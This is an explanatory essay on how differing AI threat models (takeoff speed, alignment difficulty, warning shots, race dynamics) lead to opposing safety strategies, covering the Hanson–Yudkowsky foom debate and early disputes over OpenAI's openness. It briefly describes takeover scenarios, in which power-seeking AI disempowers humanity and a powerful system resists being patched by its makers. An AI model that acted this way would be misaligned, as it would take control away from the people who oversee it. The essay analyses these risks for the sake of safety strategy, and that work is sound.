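# Strategic disputes in AI safety that come from different threat models

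## What a threat model is and how it settles a strategy

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with harm on the largest scale, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The researchers, developers, funders and campaigners in that part agree that AI systems more capable than people may well arrive, that such systems could cause a catastrophe, and that preventing it deserves great effort. Yet they have given developers and governments opposite advice. Some have urged AI companies to publish their research, others to keep it secret. Some want everyone to stop training more capable models, while others have founded companies to train them.

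Much of this conflict seems to come from different pictures of how the catastrophe would happen. Two people who want the same outcome will favor different precautions if one expects AI to go from human ability to something far beyond it in a week and the other expects this to take ten years, with visible accidents along the way.

### Threat models and strategies

A *threat model* is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, including which systems would be involved, what steps would lead to it, how fast it would happen, and who could intervene. *Threat Models (AI)*, by Dougherty and Pfau, gives the loosest definition, which is a story of how a risk plays out. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks for a systematic assessment of the mechanisms. He compares this to NASA's study of how a space mission could go wrong, in which engineers look for failures plausible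 enough to guard against without having to prove that any of them will happen.

The best-known threat model is the power-seeking one, in which highly capable AI systems acquire power and use it to kill or disempower humanity. Bales explores another, a "polycrisis" in which disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and widening inequality arrive together, and each weakens society's ability to deal with the rest. He assumes, without argument, that power stays spread among many actors, that change stays slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent pursues one goal without limit. His tentative advice, to limit the concentration of power and protect society's capacity to reflect and cooperate, fits those assumptions. If the same changes happened within days, the advice would lose most of its use, because even excellent institutions would have no time to act.

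A *strategy*, in these disputes, is a course of action that someone recommends to a developer, a government or a movement, such as publishing research. Another example is a *pause*, which is a halt to the training of more capable models, by one developer or by all, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A *responsible scaling policy* is a developer's written commitment to make further training or release depend on safeguards once its models reach set levels of capability.

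Threat models also affect technical work on *alignment*, the effort to give AI systems the objectives and constraints their makers intend. *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, uses the example of Google Maps, which still occasionally routes a driver over a cliff despite years of engineering. Google can patch the program when this happens, but a system more powerful than its makers might resist being patched.

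Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* splits a threat model into a development model (how powerful AI gets built) and a risk model (how it leads to catastrophe), and his slides recommend different research for different threat models. If the danger is a system that picks whichever plan scores highest against a fixed goal, researchers should make it optimise less hard or have it learn the right goal from human behaviour. If the danger is a neural network that learns general skills and then, when the world changes (his example is a pandemic), stays competent but stops doing what people want, the recommendations include inspecting what concepts the network learned, hunting for cases where it generalises badly, and having it fall back on a safe default in unfamiliar conditions. Both sets of recommendations aim for the right objective, but they otherwise have little in common.

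Shah also thought that the field had no compelling threat model yet. The goal-maximiser story, for instance, has no development model, so nobody can say how likely it is. Safety researchers at DeepMind later surveyed the proposed threat models in *Threat Model Literature Review* and judged each one's strengths by how much it helped them choose among alignment projects.

### The assumptions that matter most

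The first element of a threat model is the speed of *takeoff*, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A *hard takeoff* (also "fast" or "discontinuous") is so abrupt that one project could pull far ahead before others react. The Slate Star Codex essay gives the example of an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, by 1 February. In a *gradual takeoff* (also "slow", "soft" or "continuous"), weaker systems transform the world before stronger ones arrive.

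A "gradual" takeoff can still be very fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND that language models drafted under human direction, gives two definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies a takeoff by how long it lasts. Decades to centuries is slow, months to years is moderate, and minutes to days is fast. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses economic growth. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year, which would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. A takeoff can be classified differently under the two definitions if a laboratory makes large gains before it releases anything.

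A formal model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. In the model, going from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain takes 18 months at full speed. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. For strategy, whether it counts as hard depends on whether the second-placed developer is six weeks or two years behind.

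People who expect a hard takeoff usually point to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Sarma and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory, out of public view. Gradualists expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Some people expect neither, because they think hardware, data or missing ideas would hold the loop back for a decade or more.

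The difficulty of alignment matters just as much. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that alignment is a hard technical problem. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, therefore concludes that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned system would cause extinction whether China or the United States built it. If alignment were easy, it would matter a great deal who won, and hurrying could look prudent.

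Strategy also depends on whether one expects warning. MIRI's glossary defines a "warning shot" as an AI emergency, potentially a catastrophic one, that makes the world much more aware of the danger. Anyone who expects such events before the final disaster can plan to learn from them and tighten the rules as they occur. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of planning, with triggers such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. They concede that on the shortest timelines, waiting for evidence may take too long.

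Much also depends on how many competitors there are and how careful they are. Most of the argument concerns developers of *frontier models*, those at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. *Race dynamics* are the pressure on such developers to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. The Slate Star Codex essay illustrates them with Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests and therefore finishes first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that unsafe development is faster and easier, and that a race takes time and money away from safety research. It cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many programmes,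 one careful laboratory that stops may change little.

The last question is whether governments can act in time. MIRI's plan needs an international consensus and a way to enforce it, such as control of specialised chips. MIRI grants that a halt is not politically achievable at present, so it is working on an "off switch", the technical and legal machinery that would make a halt possible later. Sceptics about governments will discount this plan, as will people who worry about *overhang*, meaning unused hardware, data or ideas that would let capability jump once a restriction ended. The usual example is chips that pile up during a pause.

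### A worked example

OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 for publishing AI research openly. The Slate Star Codex essay written in reply treats the choice between openness and secrecy as a trade-off. Openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace, which is worst if takeoff is fast and AI is difficult to control. Secrecy may leave one owner with too much power, which is the main worry if progress is slow and AI is easy to control.

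The numbers below are invented. They stand for expected loss, in arbitrary units, so lower is better.

| | Gradual, controllable takeoff | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2 | 60 |
| Secrecy | 10 | 40 |

Let *p* be the probability of a hard takeoff. Openness then has an expected loss of 2(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 2 + 58*p*. Secrecy has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 10 + 30*p*. Openness is better only if 2 + 58*p* is less than 10 + 30*p*, which requires *p* to be below 8/28, about 29%.

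Suppose Ana and Ben have identical values and accept every number in the table, but disagree about the chance of a hard takeoff. Ana puts it at 10%, which makes the expected loss 7.8 with openness and 13 with secrecy, so she tells the developer to publish. Ben puts it at 50%, which makes the expected loss 31 with openness and 25 with secrecy, so he tells the developer to keep quiet. Each will think the other's advice is dangerous, even though both did the arithmetic correctly and care equally about the outcome.

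The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether it matters. Someone at 35% and someone at 95% expect very different futures, but both choose secrecy. People at 28% and 30% choose different strategies, but at those probabilities the two strategies are almost equally good, so the disagreement matters little.

The choice of strategy depends on the assumptions behind the table's entries as well as on takeoff speed. If alignment were easier than Ben thinks, so that openness in a hard takeoff meant a loss of 45 instead of 60, the break-even point would rise to about 62% and Ben would side with Ana without changing his forecast. He would also side with her if he disliked concentrated power more and put the loss from secrecy in the gradual case at 30. That would be a difference in values, but it would look much the same from outside. A probability of hard takeoff is therefore not enough to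 act on by itself. Sarma and colleagues ask for *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities that assume some other event has or has not happened, such as a developer choosing one strategy over another.

### Cruxes

A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Ana and Ben share a crux, which is whether the chance of a hard takeoff is above or below 29%.

The word "crux" comes from *double crux*, a technique for handling disagreements taught at workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR's example is a disagreement between two people about whether pupils should wear school uniforms. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about, and that would change either person's mind about uniforms if that person turned out to be wrong about it. The statement might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each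 other by their clothes. The partners first define their terms and find a specific test case. Each then looks for their own cruxes and compares them with the other's. They imagine each possible answer to check that their conclusions would change, and they repeat the process until they reach something they can research or test.

CFAR counts finding a shared crux as progress even before anyone resolves it, because the two people now agree on what would settle the question. In the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, Sabien calls the technique preliminary and tentative. CFAR also admits that the search for cruxes is the weakest part of its method, and that a person may have something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to support the conclusion. Partial cruxes are a serious complication for AI strategy, where views on speed, alignment, warning, rivals and governments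 tend to be correlated, and refuting one of them may not change anyone's mind.

### Three questions for any dispute

The best evidence of what each side assumed is what people wrote at the time, since recollections tend to shift to fit later events.

One way to check whether the assumption produced the strategy is to change the assumption, hold everything else fixed and see whether the recommendation changes. Ben's recommendation does change. If a real person's doesn't, they probably chose it for reasons other than the scenario.

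MIRI ends its agenda with a list of its main cruxes, including fast takeoff, hard alignment and the feasibility of a halt, and states that its plans would change if these proved substantially wrong. Few strategy documents go that far, so an outsider often has to reconstruct the crux. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) did this in *Why They Disagree*, using language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether anyone could recover from a failure.

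Across all the pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements were about forecasts or causes, and about 11% were about values. That fits the idea that people disagree mostly because they expect different scenarios. But the pairs compared optimists with pessimists, and people who agree that the danger is real may disagree with each other for other reasons.

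## 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one AI project could outrun the world

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias about what would happen once AI systems could improve themselves. Hanson taught at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. They debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011 and kept returning to the subject for years afterwards. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the Jane Street debate. "Foom" was their word for a hard takeoff.

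Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would be extremely important, would probably arrive this century, and would make the economy grow very quickly. They disagreed about whether the growth would be *local*, inside a single project that left everyone else behind, or *distributed* across many companies and machines that improved together.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

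Yudkowsky started from the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are only about four times as large, yet humans outcompeted animals that had been competing for millions of years longer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review that scores both men's predictions, quotes him attributing most of the difference to algorithms, meaning how a brain processes information. If one improvement in design had such a large effect, another might too.

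The second step was recursive self-improvement, which human brains had never managed because they couldn't redesign themselves. Suppose one unit of improvement lets an AI find *k* more units, which lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total 1 + *k* + *k*² + … comes to 1/(1 − *k*), so with *k* at 0.5, improvement levels off at twice the original gain. If *k* is 1 or above, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky expected a runaway that would take weeks or hours.

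Yudkowsky also argued that the gains would stay with the project that made them. The AI programs of 2008 had so little in common that nobody could transfer what one had learned to another. Even two AIs with the same design, he said, would form their own concepts the first time they saw an apple, and would then think in different languages. Improvements to the program itself would be just as hard to pass on, so a project that found one would keep it, along with everything that followed from it.

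Yudkowsky also thought the winning project could be small. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. In the live debate he guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI, and allowed that one or two of them might account for most of the difference. This is the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which an AI outgrows the world before anyone outside the project notices.

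### Hanson's case for distributed growth

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders tell a venture capitalist that they have found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. They plan to keep the improvements to themselves, use each generation to build the next, and emerge when their costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

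The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed after displacing almost nothing. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the project, because tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He could accept a high *k* in the series above for the whole economy and still expect a low *k* for any single project, since most of what the project needed would come from outside.

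Hanson applied the same reasoning to history. By his count, mutually improving tools had changed the world's growth rate at most three times. The first farmers and industrialists gained less of an advantage over their rivals than earlier winners, such as our own form of life, which seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. He attributed this to information leaking more easily over time, partly because people shared more standards.

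None of this implied slow change. In a later restatement, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson expected a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Doubling every three months would multiply output sixteenfold in a year. (Paul Christiano's later argument with Yudkowsky was about a different matter, namely how suddenly AI would advance.)

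Hanson also thought it slightly more likely that *whole brain emulation*, a detailed scan of a human brain run as software, would arrive before hand-programmed AI. Employers could copy emulated workers cheaply, which would transform the labour market, but the workers would start out with human habits and values, so programmers would have much less to get right in advance.

Yudkowsky's best reply was to point to the human brain, which had let humans take over the world without tools like UberTool's or Engelbart's. Hanson regarded that as a one-time gain that made humans able to accumulate culture, and he credited culture with most of the progress since. In the live debate he imagined leaving a group of people with better-designed brains alone in a forest, and predicted that ordinary people with access to civilisation would still outcompete them.

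### What each scenario implied

In 2006 the Singularity Institute's website was asking for money to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's scenario explains why an organisation worried about catastrophe would want to build one. If the first system to take off will decide the future, and a small team can build it, a careful team should try to build it first with the right goals already in place, because nobody would be strong enough to correct those goals later. For the same reason, Yudkowsky cared less about limiting the AI's power than about its values. He told Hanson that a mind stronger than all others could still be "friendly" if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do.

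In a post of 16 November 2008, Hanson listed what makes the best competitor pull far ahead of the others. He advised anyone worried about a single winner to promote whatever narrows the gap, such as leaks of information, shared standards, antitrust action and deals in which firms own large parts of each other. With many AIs of similar strength, law and property could still work because no system could defy all the rest, and people could correct mistakes as they appeared. In a basement takeoff, however, leaks could help a careless project win.

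When to act also depends on which scenario one expects, because waiting is sensible only if warning shots come before disaster. In a 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson said it was too early to spend heavily on AI risk, since people would know more later and would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. In *Foom update* (2022), he wrote that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars.

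In this case, the strategy does seem to have come from the scenario. Hanson himself suggested that if Engelbart's team had had a decent chance of displacing everyone else, the rest of the world should have worried about how friendly the team's members were.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned from expert human games, but AlphaGo Zero used a single neural network and learned only by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level after three days.

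Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side. Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to slow AI down, yet the program played better without centuries of Go theory. Hanson had also expected progress to depend on parts from many companies, but one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simpler design. In about two years, computer Go had gone from no real challenge to professionals to far beyond them, without any self-improving loop. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted this either and had lost money betting against it, and he wrote that reality had been more extreme than he was.

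Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could beat the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. He had never denied that AI could advance quickly in a narrow field. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the many simple, general tools in computer science that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so finding one more proved little. He had given a similar answer after an earlier Go program, writing in *How Different AGI Software* that big lumps of innovation are rare.

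Hanson was right that Go is a poor model of the economy. Go's rules are fixed and fully known, so a program can generate unlimited practice for itself, which nobody can do for running a hospital. But he could have made the same reply to almost any single advance, so it is hard to say what would have counted against him. A commenter on his post asked what evidence should change a sceptic's mind, and one reader who leaned towards Hanson suggested a long run of AI systems that became more capable without becoming more complex.

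### Which predictions can be scored

Large language models come fairly close to that description. They also settle one of the clearest disagreements of 2008 in Yudkowsky's favor. It concerned Cyc, a database of facts about the world entered by hand. Hanson admired Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. He also thought machines would be able to use it long before they could use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing, and proposed replacing its English words with random strings to see what it could still do. Language models learned from ordinary writing and don't need Cyc.

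Yudkowsky's low estimate of the computing power AI would need has held up badly. The current era of AI dates from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. The computing power used in training then doubled about every six months until 2020. Anyone who had planned around Yudkowsky's estimate would have watched the wrong places, since the strongest systems came from companies with enormous data centres. Hanson had said that future systems would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Yudkowsky might still say that a cleverer programmer could have managed with a desktop, and nobody can prove otherwise.

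The other predictions are harder to score. AI has advanced much further than brain emulation, as Yudkowsky expected, but both men gave such wide date ranges that this is weak evidence. On sharing, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* declares Hanson the clear winner, because most developers now use the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps everyone. Some commenters objected that developers mostly retrain their models from scratch, and that separately trained models can exchange very little of what they have learned. Both observations seem correct. But whether one project could get far ahead of the rest probably depends more on how much companies copy each other's methods, since that is how rivals catch up.

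It is also unclear who was right about the number of insights. The transformer is a simple idea that turned out to apply very widely, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements. Yudkowsky later claimed that models like GPT-3 were simpler and more general than even he had argued in the debate, but the review did not find in the book the argument he remembered making. He had predicted that an AI able to do biology research as well as people would also be able to learn many other jobs, which is a claim about breadth rather than simplicity.

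The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall. That verdict depends on how much weight each question gets, and several readers came away with the opposite impression.

General-purpose models from several close competitors fit each picture only in part. A single model can write software and answer legal questions, which is nearer to Yudkowsky's general mind than to Hanson's market of specialised parts. Yet companies make these models by training them on huge amounts of human writing with huge amounts of hardware, and their rivals soon produce something similar. That is nearer to Hanson's view, although he imagined improvement spread over a whole economy, and the leading developers are few. The close competition is evidence against an early runaway by a small team, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems do most of the research themselves, which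 was always the centre of Yudkowsky's argument.

### Why naming the crux did not settle it

Hanson and Yudkowsky identified their central disagreement four days into the debate. In the comments on Hanson's 16 November post, "Friendliness Factors", Yudkowsky complained that the title was confusing and that the real subject was "Local vs. Global Takeoff". The exchange went unusually well. Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list, and Hanson added several of Yudkowsky's suggestions.

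Yudkowsky wanted to include "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more, and said that this helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and he saw no reason why AIs should build on their own gains more than human teams with good tools do. Their shared crux therefore rested on a further disagreement about whether a mind rewriting itself is just a faster kind of tool-building or something new.

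Hanson and Yudkowsky had no agreed way to settle this question because they also disagreed about method. Hanson trusted only ideas that had already made successful predictions. In practice that meant economics, which explains a lot about firms and tools. Yudkowsky thought that an event with so few precedents had to be understood by reasoning about its causes, and he drew on the evolution of the brain. Each method made the evidence its user preferred seem the most relevant. In 2017, Hanson conceded that neither view could be easily and clearly proven wrong.

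The event hasn't happened in the form either man described, and people still disagree about how near it is. The autumn 2026 essay *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts a guess by the research group METR that AI caused most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress with economists' evidence that each advance takes more resources than the last.

Hanson's conclusions have barely changed. In *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira (2024) revisited the 2008 arguments with him in light of newer systems, and put Hanson's probability of doom below 1% and his own at about 50%. These figures partly reflect what each person counts as doom. One reader of the 2023 review recalled Hanson giving about a 30% chance that humans would be extinct within a year of human-level AI, and another pointed out that many people would regard even Hanson's optimistic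 future as a catastrophe. If so, agreement about local takeoff would have brought Hanson's and Yudkowsky's strategies closer but would not have made them want the same future.

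## 2015–2018: OpenAI's case for openness and its first critics

OpenAI started on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were its co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was its research director, and Greg Brockman was its chief technology officer. Its donors committed $1 billion. Seven years earlier, Hanson had suggested that leaks and shared standards could stop one AI project from pulling far ahead. OpenAI's founders wanted to run a laboratory on a similar principle. Their first critics also feared an AI catastrophe, but thought that publishing the research would make one more likely.

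### The founders' argument

At its launch, OpenAI (2015) promised that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", spread as broadly and evenly as possible.

*Should AI Be Open?* quotes an interview in which Musk and Altman explained OpenAI's case for openness to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others wanted a small number, and that many was probably better. Altman was afraid of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, but said everyone would be able to use them, instead of just Google.

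Levy asked whether OpenAI's openness would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that people already contain bad actors because most humans are good and can act together. He said many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one in the same way, but nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times stronger than anything else if it fell into the wrong hands or went "off the rails".

The founders therefore feared that a single owner would have a vastly superior AI, and they had Google in mind. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, and Musk described OpenAI as a "counterweight to Google" in a 2023 tweet (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The founders' remedy works only if many people get AIs of similar strength at about the same time, the owners can control them, and defenders can keep up with attackers.

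The founders did leave themselves room to withhold some of their work. Their announcement said they wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the copy Conn (2015) published the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later, but OpenAI's own page now lacks "safely". Altman had also emailed Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

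### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published *Should AI Be Open?* on 17 December 2015. It opens with an imaginary history in which some rich and thoughtful people in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from parts of a Model T engine, and post the instructions to every household in the world. This prevents a monopoly, but a bomb built slightly wrong destroys the hemisphere, and within a week everyone is dead.

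Alexander thought that Levy and the founders were wrong to focus on Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil could use a superintelligent AI only if somebody had worked out how to control one, and Alexander thought that was more than anyone could expect. He worried more about Dr. Amoral, who would win any fair race because he skips the safety tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join the careful side and give it a lead. Publishing the research would remove that lead.

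His argument had two premises. One was that a hard takeoff was likely enough to worry about. He imagined scoring animals by how much evolutionary work went into their intelligence, with cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. The last tenth of a point separates an animal that lions eat from one that has to pass laws to save the lions. If much of the remaining difference is a matter of size, then computers, which don't have to fit through a birth canal, might cross it quickly. There would be little point in giving everyone an AI if the AIs were going to slip out of everyone's control soon afterwards. (This is close to Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees, and Hanson's objection about culture applies to it as well.)

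The other premise was that AI is hard to control. Tests on an AI about as smart as a cow may reveal little about how it will behave once it is smarter than people, so a careful developer would need a long time to prepare it, and would lose that time once the program was public.

Alexander's main objection depended on the two premises, and he granted the founders' case if both are false. If AI develops slowly from below human ability to above it, he wrote, there will probably be many roughly equal AIs that people can adjust until they cooperate. The worry is then who controls them, and "it is here that OpenAI's model makes the most sense". He still thought the benefit was modest in that world, because competitors had outflanked Microsoft when it looked unbeatable, and governments break up companies that grow too strong.

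He also considered a fast takeoff in which AIs remain obedient. He preferred secrecy in that case too, because openness might let Dr. Evil defeat an army before any government noticed. He never worked through the remaining combination, in which progress is slow and control is hard.

At the end, Alexander wondered whether he had misread the founders. People in the field had told him that competition was heating up, and OpenAI might be a desperate gamble by careful people who were losing. If so, the founders might have shared his threat model entirely but thought they had no better option.

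### "Yup"

Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, emailed Musk on 2 January 2016 after seeing him, Altman and their colleagues praise open source in interviews. Hassabis warned that open source would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay, said there were other important considerations, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the thread from the record of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

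Musk forwarded the essay to Sutskever, who replied that it was about a hard takeoff. He wrote that if one occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He didn't dispute this argument. He thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes".

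Musk answered "Yup", with Altman and Brockman copied in, less than an hour after Hassabis had written.

Sutskever quickly identified the crux of the dispute and described how OpenAI's policy ought to change. He seems to have accepted the critics' argument about the final stage, and to have disagreed with them mainly in thinking that stage was still far off. But he gave no probability for a hard takeoff and didn't say how OpenAI would know that one was close. The thread contains no answer to Hassabis.

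Both sides also had motives that had little to do with scenarios. Sutskever said the short-term reason for openness was hiring. Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI was meant to counterbalance. In 2017, in another email that Internal Tech Emails lists, Sutskever reminded Musk of his worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a person can.) A leading laboratory benefits when its challengers keep their results to themselves, though Hassabis could still have been right.

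None of this was public at the time, and critics spent the next year or more arguing against a policy that OpenAI's leaders had already privately agreed to abandon at some point.

### Bostrom's analysis

Nick Bostrom wrote the most careful analysis of the question, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He takes openness to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and freely publishing algorithms and ideas. He thinks the answer depends heavily on how far ahead one looks.

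In the short term, openness is mostly good. Free release spreads the benefits because any number of people can use the same code at little extra cost, but the effect is small since so much was already public. Over a somewhat longer period, openness might discourage investment, because a company earns less from ideas it can't keep to itself. But it also saves duplicated work and, as Sutskever said, helps with recruitment, because talented researchers like to publish to build their reputations. Bostrom guessed that a laboratory choosing to be more open would speed up progress, and that faster progress would be good on balance over this period.

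Two problems make the long term different. The *control problem* is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get whoever has such an AI to use it for the common good. Bostrom gives the most weight to the effect of openness on competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in hardware and data, and more of them will be close to the leader as advanced AI nears completion. Suppose the final safety work takes six months after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead must skip it or let a less careful developer go first. A safety measure that makes the AI run a hundred times slower creates the same difficulty.

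Bostrom shows that openness could make it easier for one small group to control the future, the opposite of what OpenAI's founders hoped. He uses a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. In it, an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and has all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people, the probability for each idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to have them all.

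As an invented example, if *ry* is 0.1 and the team has ten people, *p* is about 0.095, *q* is about 0.63, and *q*/*p* is about 6.6. If the AI needs five ideas and everybody works in secret, the team is roughly 13,000 times as likely to succeed as the loner. If four of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed. When hardware is plentiful and one last insight triggers the takeoff, openness therefore makes it more likely that a small group gains control of the future, which is the outcome OpenAI's founders most wanted to avoid.

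Bostrom was equally unconvinced that many AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same published code might also all have the same flaw. He could imagine the founders' plan working if developers gave their AIs different goals and a state were strong enough to keep order among the AIs, but he doubted that the balance would last.

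His advice also depended on what a developer is open about:

- *Safety techniques.* Sharing these seemed "unambiguously good", provided it didn't reveal too much else.
- *Goals and governance.* Openness here is generally welcome, because competitors who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to rush.
- *Capabilities.* Disclosure helps society prepare, but it might make the race worse.
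- *Science and source code.* Here timing matters. If advanced AI is far away, then whatever a laboratory publishes today would have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness costs little.

The last item supports Sutskever's private plan to start open and close later. But Bostrom noted that if a developer can reverse its openness, the policy isn't a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Preventing a monopoly was the main reason for openness, and OpenAI couldn't really offer a guarantee against one while keeping the option to close.

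Bostrom also identified a disagreement about values that could be mistaken for one about scenarios. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has more reason to favour openness, because faster progress might bring life-extending technology in time to help those people, and close competition makes them more likely to share in the benefits. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about reducing the risk of extinction.

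### Hoffman's charge

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, made its largest grant so far, to OpenAI, and received a seat on OpenAI's board. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman responded with *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He cited Alexander and Bostrom on the danger of publishing, but he objected mainly to OpenAI's existence.

Hoffman argued that DeepMind had once been so far ahead that it could have stopped to check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but that it now had a credible rival. Each laboratory trusts itself more than it trusts the other, so each has a reason to skip safety steps if it thinks the other might finish first. The danger is greatest in a fast takeoff, where people get only one chance.

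Hoffman wrote that however dangerous DeepMind was by itself, a race made it more dangerous. This objection is harder for OpenAI to answer than Alexander's. OpenAI could answer Alexander's by publishing less, but it would still have been a close competitor to DeepMind. Hoffman's argument seems right about accidents, because a hurried developer makes more of them. It is less convincing about the founders' fear of a dictatorship, since a strong rival limits what the leading developer can do. People who disagreed about whether accidents or dictatorship was the bigger threat would naturally disagree about whether OpenAI should exist.

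Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, publishing was good, and the harm was in drawing money and attention away from long-term safety research. Later events count against this part of his argument, because the most general AI systems that now exist came from the line of work he was describing.

### The retreat from openness

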